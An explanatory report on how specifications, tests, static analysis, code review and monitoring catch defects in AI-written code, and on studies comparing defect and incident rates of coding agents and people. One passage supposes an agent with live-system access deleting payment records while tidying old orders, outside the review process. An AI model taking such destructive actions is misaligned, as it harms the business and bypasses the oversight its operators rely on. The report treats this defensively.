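# Tests, specifications, code review and architecture as safeguards for AI-written software

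## What checks does code pass before it is deployed, and what changes when AI writes it?

Teams keep changing the source code, or written instructions, of most software to add features, repair faults and replace old parts. Any of these changes can break something that used to work, so a change normally goes through a series of checks before deployment, when real users start to depend on it. Programmers call the whole process the software development life cycle. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes it as running from planning through coding and testing to release.

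Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of this code. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (the full body of source code behind a product), edit its files, run commands and propose finished changes. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how such an agent can take a feature request in ordinary language, write the code, write and run tests, fix the faults that turn up, and prepare a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, open to checks and review before anyone accepts it. Accepting it is called merging, and undoing a merged change is called reverting.

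A defect is a fault in the code that can make it behave in unintended ways. A failure is an instance of running software behaving wrongly. A defect can remain in a system for years without causing a failure if no user triggers it, and many failures are caused by something other than a defect, such as a dead disk or an expired certificate. A safeguard is any standing check or constraint that prevents defects or catches them before they do harm. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, use "guardrail" to mean much the same thing, and distinguish preventive guardrails, which shape code before it is written, from detective ones, which examine it afterwards.

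### How much of the code AI now writes

The best current estimate for ordinary companies is that AI writes a little over half of their code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts the share at 51.9% for April to June 2026. DX, which sells software that measures developers' work, based the figure on self-reports from developers at more than 400 companies. Code counted as AI-authored if AI generated it and no person then rewrote it heavily. Justin Reock, DX's deputy technology chief, says in the company's podcast *AI in engineering* that the figure covers merged code.

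DX acknowledges that this number is imprecise. Developers may overlook code from fully autonomous agents, or they may exaggerate because they think their employer wants to see AI use. DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that people hand to AI, which is not quite a count of lines. The rise is steep in both available sources, but its exact speed is uncertain. The newsletter compares 51.9% with 27.4% in DX's first-quarter analysis, while DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* gives 34% for the first quarter and 24% for the quarter before.

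Some AI developers report much higher shares for their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines it merged to production in May to its model Claude. The company's leaders had earlier estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* asked the company to state exactly what it measured and included, which it does for the newer figure. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article adds that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

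Counts of pull requests produce different figures again. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used GitHub's own annual figures to report that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Many of these proposals will never be merged. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which looks for the marks that agents leave on public pull requests, found them on 32.5% of its sample up to late September. AI World (2026) mapped a million repositories and found that in critical open-source software, agents were co-authors on only 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. Methods that depend on marks miss code that developers copy from an AI tool and submit under their own names, so the public counts are probably too low.

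### One change, from request to deployment

Suppose an online shop wants its support staff to be able to give customers their money back. The team asks a coding agent for a refund function and gives it one rule: the function must never return more than the customer paid. The agent produces something like this:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.amount_paid:
        raise RefundError("Refund exceeds amount paid")
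    send_money(order.customer, amount)
    order.refunds.append(amount)
```

The second line compares the refund with the amount paid, and the last line records the refund. But the comparison leaves out any earlier refunds. On a 100-dollar order, two refunds of 60 dollars both pass, because each is less than 100, and the shop returns 120 dollars. The refunds on an order should total no more than the amount paid, but the code checks each one separately, so n refunds can return up to n times that amount. A small change fixes this by adding the earlier refunds to the new one before the comparison.

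The first check, a specification, comes before any code is written. It states what the software must do, in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. Writing one is meant to catch misunderstandings about what people want while they are still easy to correct. Here the specification is a single sentence. It rules out the double refund if read carefully, but it doesn't mention that a customer might ask for a partial refund twice.

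The next checks inspect the code itself. In many languages a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects code that is malformed or that mixes incompatible kinds of data. Static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, looks for known bad patterns such as a variable that is never set, a password in plain text, or user input that reaches a database command unfiltered. The refund function contains none of these patterns, and a general-purpose analyser has no rule about refunds, so it reports no problem.

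Tests run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. They are meant to catch wrong behaviour, including regressions, where a change breaks something that worked before. All the automated tests for a codebase make up its test suite. Two obvious tests for the refund function would be to refund 60 dollars on a 100-dollar order and expect success, and to refund 150 dollars on a fresh 100-dollar order and expect an error. The faulty function passes both. To expose the fault, someone has to think of testing two refunds on the same order.

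Continuous integration automatically builds and tests every proposed change, usually on a clean machine. It catches code that works only on its author's computer, and changes that break a distant part of the product the author didn't think to test. It makes sure that checks are run every time, but it can only run the ones the team has given it, and the refund function passes all of them.

The next check is code review, in which someone or something other than the author reads a proposed change before it is merged. It is the step best placed to catch a sound solution to the wrong problem, a missing requirement or a design that will cause trouble later. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code recommends running the tests and static analysis first, then asking whether the change fits its purpose and the project's architecture, meaning how the codebase is divided into parts and which parts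 may depend on which. The guide then covers readability and any outside packages the change brings in, since AI tools sometimes invent packages that don't exist. In the refund example, a reviewer checking that the code matches the request will find a rule about the amount paid and a line that appears to enforce it, but a reviewer who has handled refunds before might well ask about a second refund.

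Merging can introduce its own defects. Two changes that each pass every check can still fail to work together once both are in the main version, so careful teams test the combination before or just after they merge.

In a gradual release, the team first gives the new version to a small share of its users, perhaps one in a hundred, and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. This catches failures that appear only with real traffic or data, such as a crash on an unusual address or a page that slows down under load. Second refunds on one order are rare, so the trial group could easily produce none before the release reaches everyone, and if one did happen, there would be no crash to alert the team.

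The last check is monitoring, the continuous measurement of the running system, usually its error counts and response times. These measures can catch problems that the earlier steps missed, but only after some users have encountered them. In this case, neither error counts nor response times would change. A daily comparison of refunds with payments would reveal the loss, if the shop had set one up.

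The defect passes every step even though nobody skipped one. A fuller specification, a test with two refunds, or a reviewer who asked the right question could have stopped it, but only if a person or tool had supplied the one fact missing from the request, that multiple refunds on an order add up.

All of these checks depend on the agent submitting its work as a proposed change. An agent with a password to the live system can bypass them. If someone asks it to tidy up old orders and it deletes the payment records, the harm comes from its action, and there may be no defective code. The defences against that are mostly narrow permissions, approval before destructive commands and good backups. Tests, specifications, review and architecture guard against defective code that goes through the normal process.

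### What is different when AI is the author

People also write defects like the refund one, and how their defect rate compares with that of coding agents is a separate question. But the checks described above were developed for code written by people, and several things teams could assume about human authors do not hold for coding agents.

When AI writes code, there is much more to check. EconoTimes reported that GitHub's count of agent-drafted pull requests reached 110 million in September 2026, about six times the March number. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the real gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, but all of that code still has to be checked. A team can rent more machines to run tests, but its reviewers can't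 read eight times faster, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. Consistent with this, a study of more than 700 software firms found that agents greatly increased the code developers produced but did not increase the software companies shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

The changes seem to be getting larger as well. DX found that the median pull request at its client companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a rise of about 64%. Reock offers two explanations in DX's podcast: AI tends to write wordier code, and a developer facing a 45-minute build may put five quick features into one pull request to avoid waiting five times. His colleague Brian Houck worries that large changes are harder to review and revert, and that reviewers are more tempted to approve them unread.

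The evidence on size is mixed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular open-source Python projects and from November 2025 or earlier. They judged most of the differences too small to matter much in practice. This need not contradict DX's findings, because DX followed companies over time as everyone in them took up AI, while the open-source study compared people with agents that are now about a year old.

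AI also changes how wrong code looks, though this is harder to measure. Clumsy code from a beginner has visible warning signs, such as odd names, missing error messages and a muddled structure. AI-written code rarely has them. Stolze and Strässle, who interviewed five software practitioners, use the term "false correctness" for code that appears right at first glance but is hard to validate in its context. Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but GitHub, which itself sells a coding agent, also tells reviewers to be sceptical of code that "looks right" but does not match their intent. The refund function, for example, has sensible names, a clear error message, and a check exactly where a reader would look for one.

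Every request leaves most of its requirements unwritten, because people assume that whoever does the work knows the business or will ask. An engineer who had spent a year at the shop would probably know about partial refunds or would ask the finance team. One of the architects whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said that language models do not challenge a weak specification the way an experienced engineer does, so its weaknesses go straight into the code. Two others had seen AI tools copy incomplete or outdated patterns from the existing codebase into new code. Some teams try to supply the missing information in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for coding agents working in a repository, but this helps only with what somebody remembered to include.

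Finally, there may be nobody who understands the code. When a person writes a function, they have worked through it and colleagues can ask them about it. An agent's pull request can reach production after someone has only skimmed it. One of the engineers in the same interviews described such code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", and a manager said he could no longer change parts of his system because he could not trace why they were where they were. In DX's larger surveys, developers increasingly say they are comfortable modifying the code in front of them, but they are less confident than before that their changes will not break something in production. Those two answers used to rise and fall together. A plausible explanation is that agents have made code easier to change without making the effects of a change easier to predict. At the shop, a developer could then get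 the refund function changed in a minute and still not know to look at it when the accounts fail to balance.

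## How many defects does AI-written code contain, compared with human code?

Published estimates range from about half as many problems in AI-written changes as in human-written ones to nearly twice as many. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted, how large the changes were and which agent wrote them. Studies comparing agent and human changes in popular open-source projects in 2025 mostly found small differences per change. Projects that adopted AI tools still ended up with more warnings in total, partly because they had more code. There is little evidence on models released in 2026, and nearly all of it concerns security.

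### Five things researchers count

Nobody can count every defect in a program, so researchers count things they can observe that should correlate with the number of defects. They usually count issues flagged by reviewers, static-analysis warnings, reverts, confirmed bugs, or vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker could exploit). These measures can give very different results for the same code, as the refund function from the previous section shows.

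A static analyser misses the double refund in that function, but it would flag an unused variable in a correct one. Most static-analysis warnings concern code smells, features that make code harder to read or change without making it misbehave. A reviewer might flag the missing sum and also object to two variable names, making three issues. The number of issues depends a good deal on the reviewer.

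The team probably wouldn't revert the function either. The shop still needs refunds, so whoever found the fault would add the missing sum and keep the rest. Teams also revert changes that have no defects, for example when a launch is delayed or somebody changes their mind.

Confirmed bugs are an imperfect measure of defects, because somebody has to find each fault, report it and persuade the project's maintainers that it is real. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers had confirmed only about a quarter of them. It also found that AI had played a part in 8.3% of reports by the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% in 2024, and was increasingly used to find the bugs. A project whose users search its code with AI may confirm more bugs than before, even if the code hasn't changed.

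Some researchers work backwards from repairs instead. They search a project's history for commits (saved changes, which make up a pull request) whose messages contain words like "fix" or "crash". For each repair, they find the earlier commit that last changed the repaired lines and treat it as the source of the bug. Once someone had fixed the double refund, this procedure, known as SZZ, would trace it to the agent's faulty comparison. SZZ misses bugs that nobody has fixed, and a search for "fix" also picks up spelling corrections.

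### Studies that count issues and warnings

The comparison least favourable to AI comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code-review software. Its *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 open-source pull requests. The AI-authored ones averaged 10.83 issues, about 1.7 times the human average of 6.45. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common. Issues that the company rated critical or major were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common.

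CodeRabbit did the analysis itself, using its own classification of issues, and it has a commercial interest in showing that AI code needs review. It also had to infer authorship, labelling 320 pull requests as AI-authored because they showed signs of AI involvement and assuming that people had written the other 150. The company admits that some of those 150 may also contain AI code. Such mislabelling would normally make a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created the gap.

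Pull request size is a more plausible explanation. The figures are issues per pull request, so an agent that puts more code into each one would have more issues even if its code were just as good line for line. Pull requests with unusually many issues were also much more common in the AI group, which raised its average.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five AI tools, drawn from 6,299 GitHub projects with data up to March 2026. They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit, and counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. By this measure, 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits averaged more than 17 issues each.

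Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues. Only 1,650 commits, or about one in 180, introduced correctness issues, which can make a program fail when it runs. More than four-fifths of these issues came from using a name that the code never defines. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin added a call that passed a variable, "cache", that wasn't defined there. The program would crash whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

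The same commits also cleaned up older code, removing 439,817 code smells while adding 432,748. But they added more correctness issues than they removed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

None of this shows whether people would have done better. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues left out a human comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which would make a supposedly human sample unreliable. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

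A smaller study, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), looked only at bug fixes. It ran SonarQube, a widely used static analyser, on 1,210 fixes that five AI agents had written and Python projects had merged. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. SonarQube classed only 48 of the new issues as bugs, but it put 41 of those in its most severe category. Nearly half of the 48 were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which normally make a Python program stop with an error.

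The researchers found no statistically significant difference among the five agents in the number of issues per changed line. The raw counts differed widely, and a single fix by Cursor accounted for 233 of that agent's 331 issues. This study has no human comparison either, so it can't show whether a person's bug fix is safer than an agent's.

### What changes when a project adopts AI tools

Researchers can track whole projects instead of working out whether a person or an AI wrote each line. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

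The researchers used the projects and months without Cursor to predict how many static-analysis warnings each adopter would have had without the tool. This let them separate Cursor's effect from ordinary growth. The average difference between the natural logarithms of the actual and predicted numbers was 0.264, which means adopters had about 30% more warnings than predicted (e^0.264 ≈ 1.30). The same calculation for complexity gave 0.348, an increase of about 41%. Complexity here is a SonarQube score for how hard code is to follow, summed over the whole codebase.

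The warning and complexity figures are totals, so they tend to rise as a codebase grows, and adopters added far more code than usual during their first two months with Cursor. When He and colleagues fitted a second model with closer controls for the growth of each codebase, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. They conclude that projects using Cursor may not produce more warnings than other projects growing at the same speed. The remaining 9% suggests that the code was somewhat more complex than its size alone would predict. The comparison projects could have been using other AI tools, so these figures compare Cursor with normal practice at the time rather than with programming without AI.

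*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for coding agents, which most of the projects studied adopted in the spring and summer of 2025. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, warnings rose by 18% and complexity by 35%. In 117 projects that had already used AI editors, warnings rose by 19% and complexity by 43%, though with so few projects the rise in warnings was not statistically significant.

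The projects that had used AI editors earlier added no more code than before, so it is harder to attribute their growing complexity to size. But their complexity had already risen relative to that of the comparison projects two months before the first pull request from an agent. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as concerning. If something other than the agent caused the early rise, it may well have caused some of the later rise too.

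### What happens to changes after they are merged

AI-written code does better in studies that follow individual changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from popular GitHub projects, dated December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 written by people. Kraishan reports that projects reverted 6.1% of merged Codex changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human changes and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

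These percentages are the share of changes whose main file later saw some kind of revert, which may not have undone the change itself. For each merged pull request, Kraishan found the file it had changed most, looked up every commit that touched that file during the next 90 days, and flagged commits whose messages looked like reverts. He describes no step that checks which change was undone. If an agent repaired a file and the team then reverted a colleague's unrelated change to the same file, the agent's repair could count as reverted. The share of changes that a team explicitly reverted is probably lower for every group, but the data don't allow a correction. The method also misses cases where somebody rewrote the code without labelling the change a revert.

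This flaw doesn't obviously explain why Codex did so well. Files that change often should see more reverts, but the files Codex changed had slightly more later commits than the ones people changed. The choice of projects could matter more. All the human changes came from 810 projects where agents were also active, and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The revert figure for Codex is based on 17,756 changes, so at least 8,000 of them must come from projects without any human changes in the sample. Those projects may have handled mistakes differently.

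Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also applied the SZZ procedure to the agent and human pull requests whose sizes they had compared. They split each project's period of agent use into four equal stages. In every stage, a smaller share of the agent changes than of the human changes had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and even there it was negligible.

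The agents may have had easier work. Across the wider set of pull requests in the study, developers used them mainly for documentation, dependency updates, and tests. The researchers compared two groups with equal numbers of changes at each stage of a project, but did not match them by type of task. Mistakes in documentation rarely cause crashes, so a group with more documentation changes should look safer on this measure.

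Researchers can get around this problem by assigning the tasks themselves. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other developers, who extended it without AI. Developers who inherited code written with AI did not differ significantly from those who inherited code written without it, either in how long they took or in the quality of the code they wrote.

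That is fairly good evidence that AI help did not make the code much harder to work with. But it is not a count of defects, and it comes from late 2024, when AI assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat. The lead author works at CodeScene, and the experiment measured code quality with that company's own score.

The best source on defects that a company recorded in its own work is *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It makes another before-and-after comparison, using the internal logs of a large Chinese carmaker that had introduced an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. The assistant did not significantly reduce defect density (the number of defects relative to the amount of code), and the defects that did occur were more severe.

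The result also varied with how developers used the assistant. Chat use was associated with more defects and more severe ones, while code completion was associated with fewer but more severe defects. Perhaps code completion prevents small slips, such as mistyped names, but not serious mistakes. Developers may also turn to chat for harder problems, and that difficulty would then explain the extra defects. These results come from a single company using an assistant rather than an agent, but they show that a count of defects can miss a change in their severity.

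### Security flaws

The most recent figures concern security and come from Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws and regularly tests AI models on a fixed set of problems. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, covers 80 coding tasks, which Veracode says span four programming languages and four kinds of vulnerability. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks in which its code avoids the flaw being tested for.

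In July, more than 100 models passed an average of 56% of the tasks, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) described progress as stalled. That was out of date by late October, when Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, each passed 73%, up from 68% for the best model in July.

Some flaws are much harder for models to avoid than others. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. In the July test, large models did no better than small ones, and coding models did no better than general ones.

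The 27% failure rate comes from tasks where a known flaw is a real possibility. Much everyday code carries no such risk, so the rate doesn't mean that 27% of all the code these models write is vulnerable. The scores also compare models with each other rather than with people, who would fail some of the same tasks. In a real project, an agent can run a security scanner on its own code and fix the flaws it finds before anyone sees the code.

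Comparisons from real projects disagree on whether AI-written code has more security problems than human code. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. People left passwords or access keys in the code in 2.2% of their pull requests, compared with 0.9% for agents. CodeRabbit, by contrast, reported security issues up to 2.74 times as often in AI-authored changes as in human ones.

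Both could be right, because they looked for different things. A search for text patterns can find a password typed into the source code, but it can't tell whether a program checks that a customer is allowed to see the order they requested. Missing checks like this were among the most prominent flaws in CodeRabbit's results. They are also closer to the double refund, which was caused by a missing check too.

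Published vulnerabilities, which security researchers and software makers list in public databases, would be stronger evidence because they are specific flaws in released software. To attribute one to AI, somebody has to find the commit that introduced it, and that commit has to contain a trace of the AI tool. A count alone also wouldn't show whether AI code is worse than human code, because the count will keep rising as AI writes more. If AI writes half of all code and accounts for half of the vulnerabilities, for example, it is no worse than people. A fair comparison would divide the number of vulnerabilities from AI and from people by the amount of code each wrote, but none of the studies above provides such a rate.

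### Size, tasks and tools

If one author makes larger changes than another, a much higher share of their changes can contain defects, even if both are equally careful. Suppose every line of code has a one in a thousand chance of containing a defect, whoever writes it. A change of L lines contains at least one defect with probability 1 − 0.999^L. The median human pull request in Kraishan's sample changed 52 lines, which gives a probability of about 5%. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, which gives about 39%.

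The table lists size alongside two of the outcomes described above. The last column comes from Cynthia and colleagues, who had only 15 fixes from Claude Code and 40 from Cursor, so the percentages for those two tools are very uncertain.

| Author | Median lines changed (Kraishan) | Merged changes with a later revert in the main file (Kraishan) | Merged bug fixes that added an issue (Cynthia and colleagues) |
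|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% | not studied |
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | 26.0% |
| Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | 53.3% |

Measuring defects per line of code favors long-winded code. If an agent uses 200 lines for a job that a person does in 100, and each leaves one defect, the agent's defect density is half the person's, although the user is no better off. A similar effect appears in Kraishan's results. He counts the later commits to a change's main file, divides by the number of lines in the change, and finds that Claude Code needed the least follow-up work of any group, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, against 5.3 for people. But at the median change sizes in the table, both rates work out to roughly two or three later commits per change. Defects per completed task would be a fairer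 measure, but researchers would have to give people and agents the same tasks.

Outside an experiment, coding agents rarely get the same tasks. Developers choose what to hand over and may choose differently for each agent, so it is difficult to tell how much of the gap between Codex and Devin reflects the quality of their code. The gap is still a reason to distrust any figure for "AI code" in general. Codex wrote 58% of the pull requests in Kraishan's sample, so an average over all of them mostly reflects Codex's results.

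Review also filters the code before these studies measure it. In the same sample, projects had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of the human ones, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's revert rate is close to the human rate, but it excludes the more than half of its pull requests that projects had declined or not yet accepted. The rate probably wouldn't hold for a team that merged everything Copilot wrote.

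Given these problems, the evidence suggests only that merged changes from the agents of 2025 were roughly as reliable as human changes in the same kind of project, with differences between tools that nobody has fully explained. The claim that AI code is generally much worse rests mainly on CodeRabbit's count, which doesn't adjust for size, and the claim that it is better rests on changes that were probably easier to begin with. The finding that adopters end up with more complex codebases is stronger, because some of the added complexity remained after He and colleagues adjusted for growth.

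### The models of 2026

Nearly all of this evidence predates the models that developers use now. Kraishan's pull requests end in July 2025, and the project data of He and colleagues end in August. The data of Agarwal and colleagues and of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues end in November 2025, and CodeRabbit published its report in December. Only Liu, Widyasari and colleagues include data from 2026, but they group all versions of a tool together, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models make fewer mistakes.

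Veracode's October results are therefore the only figures here for models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. They show clear progress on a narrow set of security problems. Other defects have probably become rarer too, at least the simple ones. Undefined names and wrong numbers of inputs usually show up as soon as an agent runs its own code, which current agents do routinely. Defects like the double refund don't show up that way. None of these studies measures how often 2026 models make such mistakes, or how often an experienced person would make them on the same task.

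The comparison is also getting harder to make. If AI now writes about half of the code that companies merge, as DX's survey suggests, a sample of purely human code is difficult to find. Developers who still write everything by hand may also be unusual in their skills or the kind of software they work on.

The amount of checking a team needs depends on the expected number of defects, which is the defect rate per change multiplied by the number of changes. If a new agent halved the rate but the team merged eight times as many changes of similar size, it would have four times as many defects to catch.

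## Do organisations that use AI coding tools have more failures in production?

They probably do, and the main reason seems to be that they release more changes. Surveys and companies' own engineering records both link heavier use of AI to more problems in production, the live system that customers use. It is less clear whether each change has also become more likely to cause a failure. Data from many companies can't fully separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over the same months.

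### Failures per change and failures per month

Software teams often judge their releases by the change failure rate. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who work in software, defines it in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as an urgent repair or a rollback to the previous version. By this definition, the double refund would not have counted as a change failure on the day of its release, because nobody would have noticed it.

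As with defects, the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the volume, which here means the number of deployments.

| Deployments a month | Change failure rate | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 200 | 6% | 12 |

In the last row the rate is only one percentage point higher than in the first, but the team must deal with 12 failures instead of five. Doubling the number of changes is realistic. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks.

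The rate also depends on how many changes a team puts in each deployment. Suppose ten changes each have a 1% chance of causing a failure. If the team deploys them one at a time, its change failure rate is 1%. If it deploys all ten together, the chance that the deployment fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, although users can expect almost the same number of failures. A rise in a company's change failure rate after it adopts AI may therefore be due to bigger releases rather than worse code.

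### What developers report

DORA's 2025 survey, run in June and July, received nearly 5,000 responses. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, meaning that teams deployed more often and got changes to users faster, but also with more instability. DORA measures instability by combining the change failure rate with the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of an incident in production.

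The 2024 survey had linked AI to a 7.2% reduction in stability and a 1.5% reduction in throughput, according to HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost*. By 2025 throughput had recovered, but stability had not. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput recovered first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

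More changes alone can't explain the 2025 result, because both parts of the instability measure are shares of deployments rather than counts. Bigger deployments or worse code could explain it, though 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code and only 10% thought it had made it worse.

All of these answers are estimates from memory. DORA asked people roughly what percentage of their changes degraded the service, and answers ranged from under 2% to over 64%, with the median between 8% and 16%. DORA uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of AI, but because each person answered at a single point in time, the survey can't show that a given team became less stable after it adopted AI. Teams with troublesome systems may have been more eager to try it. The survey also mostly covers older ways of working, since 61% of respondents had never used an AI tool in agent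 mode.

DORA describes AI as an amplifier, which helps well-run organisations and makes the problems of badly run ones worse. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that where the foundations are weak, the gain in throughput often comes with a loss of stability. In a pilot at Adidas described in the 2025 report, teams gained 20% to 30% in productivity when they got fast feedback and their systems were loosely coupled, meaning that they could change and deploy one part without coordinating with the owners of another. Teams tied to the company's central business software, where feedback was slower, gained little or nothing.

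The Adidas result appears in the report's foreword and did not come from the survey. It covers commits, pull requests and delivery speed, but not failures. It supports the idea that teams with loosely coupled systems gain more speed from AI, but it doesn't show whether they break production less often.

DORA does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the survey yet, but it released a report on the return on investment from AI in May 2026. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises it as a warning that AI without good engineering multiplies the problems a company already has. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, the figure used in the last row of the table above. The post also gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise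 of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These two increases match figures from the company Faros so closely that they almost certainly come from the same data, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### What engineering records show

Faros sells software that gathers data from a company's code repositories, task trackers and incident systems. It also sells help with managing AI coding tools, so it benefits when managers worry about those tools. Its data are still valuable because they come from records made during the work rather than from people's memories.

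Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers about two years of work by 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, up to March 2026. It compares each team's two quarters with the fewest AI users to the two with the most. In the quarters with the most users, bugs per developer were 54% higher. Monthly incidents (recorded failures in production) were 57.9% higher, and incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher.

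The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request has had the most attention, but it is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Developers in the same data merged 16.2% more pull requests each. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and total pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36). For them to rise by 242.7%, the total number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. Because each developer merged more, the number of developers would have had to fall even further.

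The way Faros combined its teams may explain the gap. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests before adopting AI and 100 after. One goes from 1 incident to 6, a rise of 500%, and the other goes from 20 to 17, a fall of 15%. The average of the two percentages is a rise of 242.5%, but the teams' combined incidents rise by less than 10%, from 21 to 23. A team-by-team average can be very large when some teams start with almost no incidents. Different figures may also come from different sets of companies, since Faros needed usable data from only six companies to report a measure.

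The comparison also has no control group of teams that kept their use of AI low, so the effect of AI can't be separated from anything else that changed over the two years. A company that gained customers or got better at recording incidents would show more incidents even if AI had no effect. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out anything that AI use didn't seem to affect. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the figures mostly describe developers working with AI tools.

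Faros has since published newer figures in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026, last updated in September), which draws on the most recent 12 months of data from the same number of developers and teams.

| Measure | Increase in the spring report | Increase in the later data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | 242.7% | 14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | 57.9% | 125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | 28.7% | 43.9% |
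| Average size of a pull request | 51.3% | 71.8% |
| Pull requests merged without review | 31.3% | 76.3% |

The later data look much more like the effect of a higher volume of pull requests. If monthly incidents rose by 125.4% and incidents per pull request by only 14.5%, the number of pull requests must have roughly doubled (2.254 ÷ 1.145 ≈ 1.97). On those figures, incidents would have almost doubled even if each pull request had been as safe as before. This calculation has the same weakness as the earlier one, because averages across teams don't have to multiply exactly, but these figures are at least consistent with each other.

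Faros takes the smaller rise in incidents per pull request as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. However, the increase in bugs per pull request was larger than in the spring. Larger pull requests may explain this. Pull request size grew by 71.8% and bugs per pull request by 43.9%, which means about 16% fewer bugs per changed line. The spring figures give about 15% fewer. Faros says it plans to examine whether its results hold after adjusting for size, and these rough calculations suggest that the adjustment could matter a great deal.

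The average time to repair a failure also rose by 25.8% in the later data. A company that used to have ten incidents a month, each lasting an hour, would now have about 22 or 23 incidents of roughly 75 minutes each, or about 28 hours of disruption a month instead of ten. This could happen without the code getting worse, if there were more of it and engineers took longer to find their way around it.

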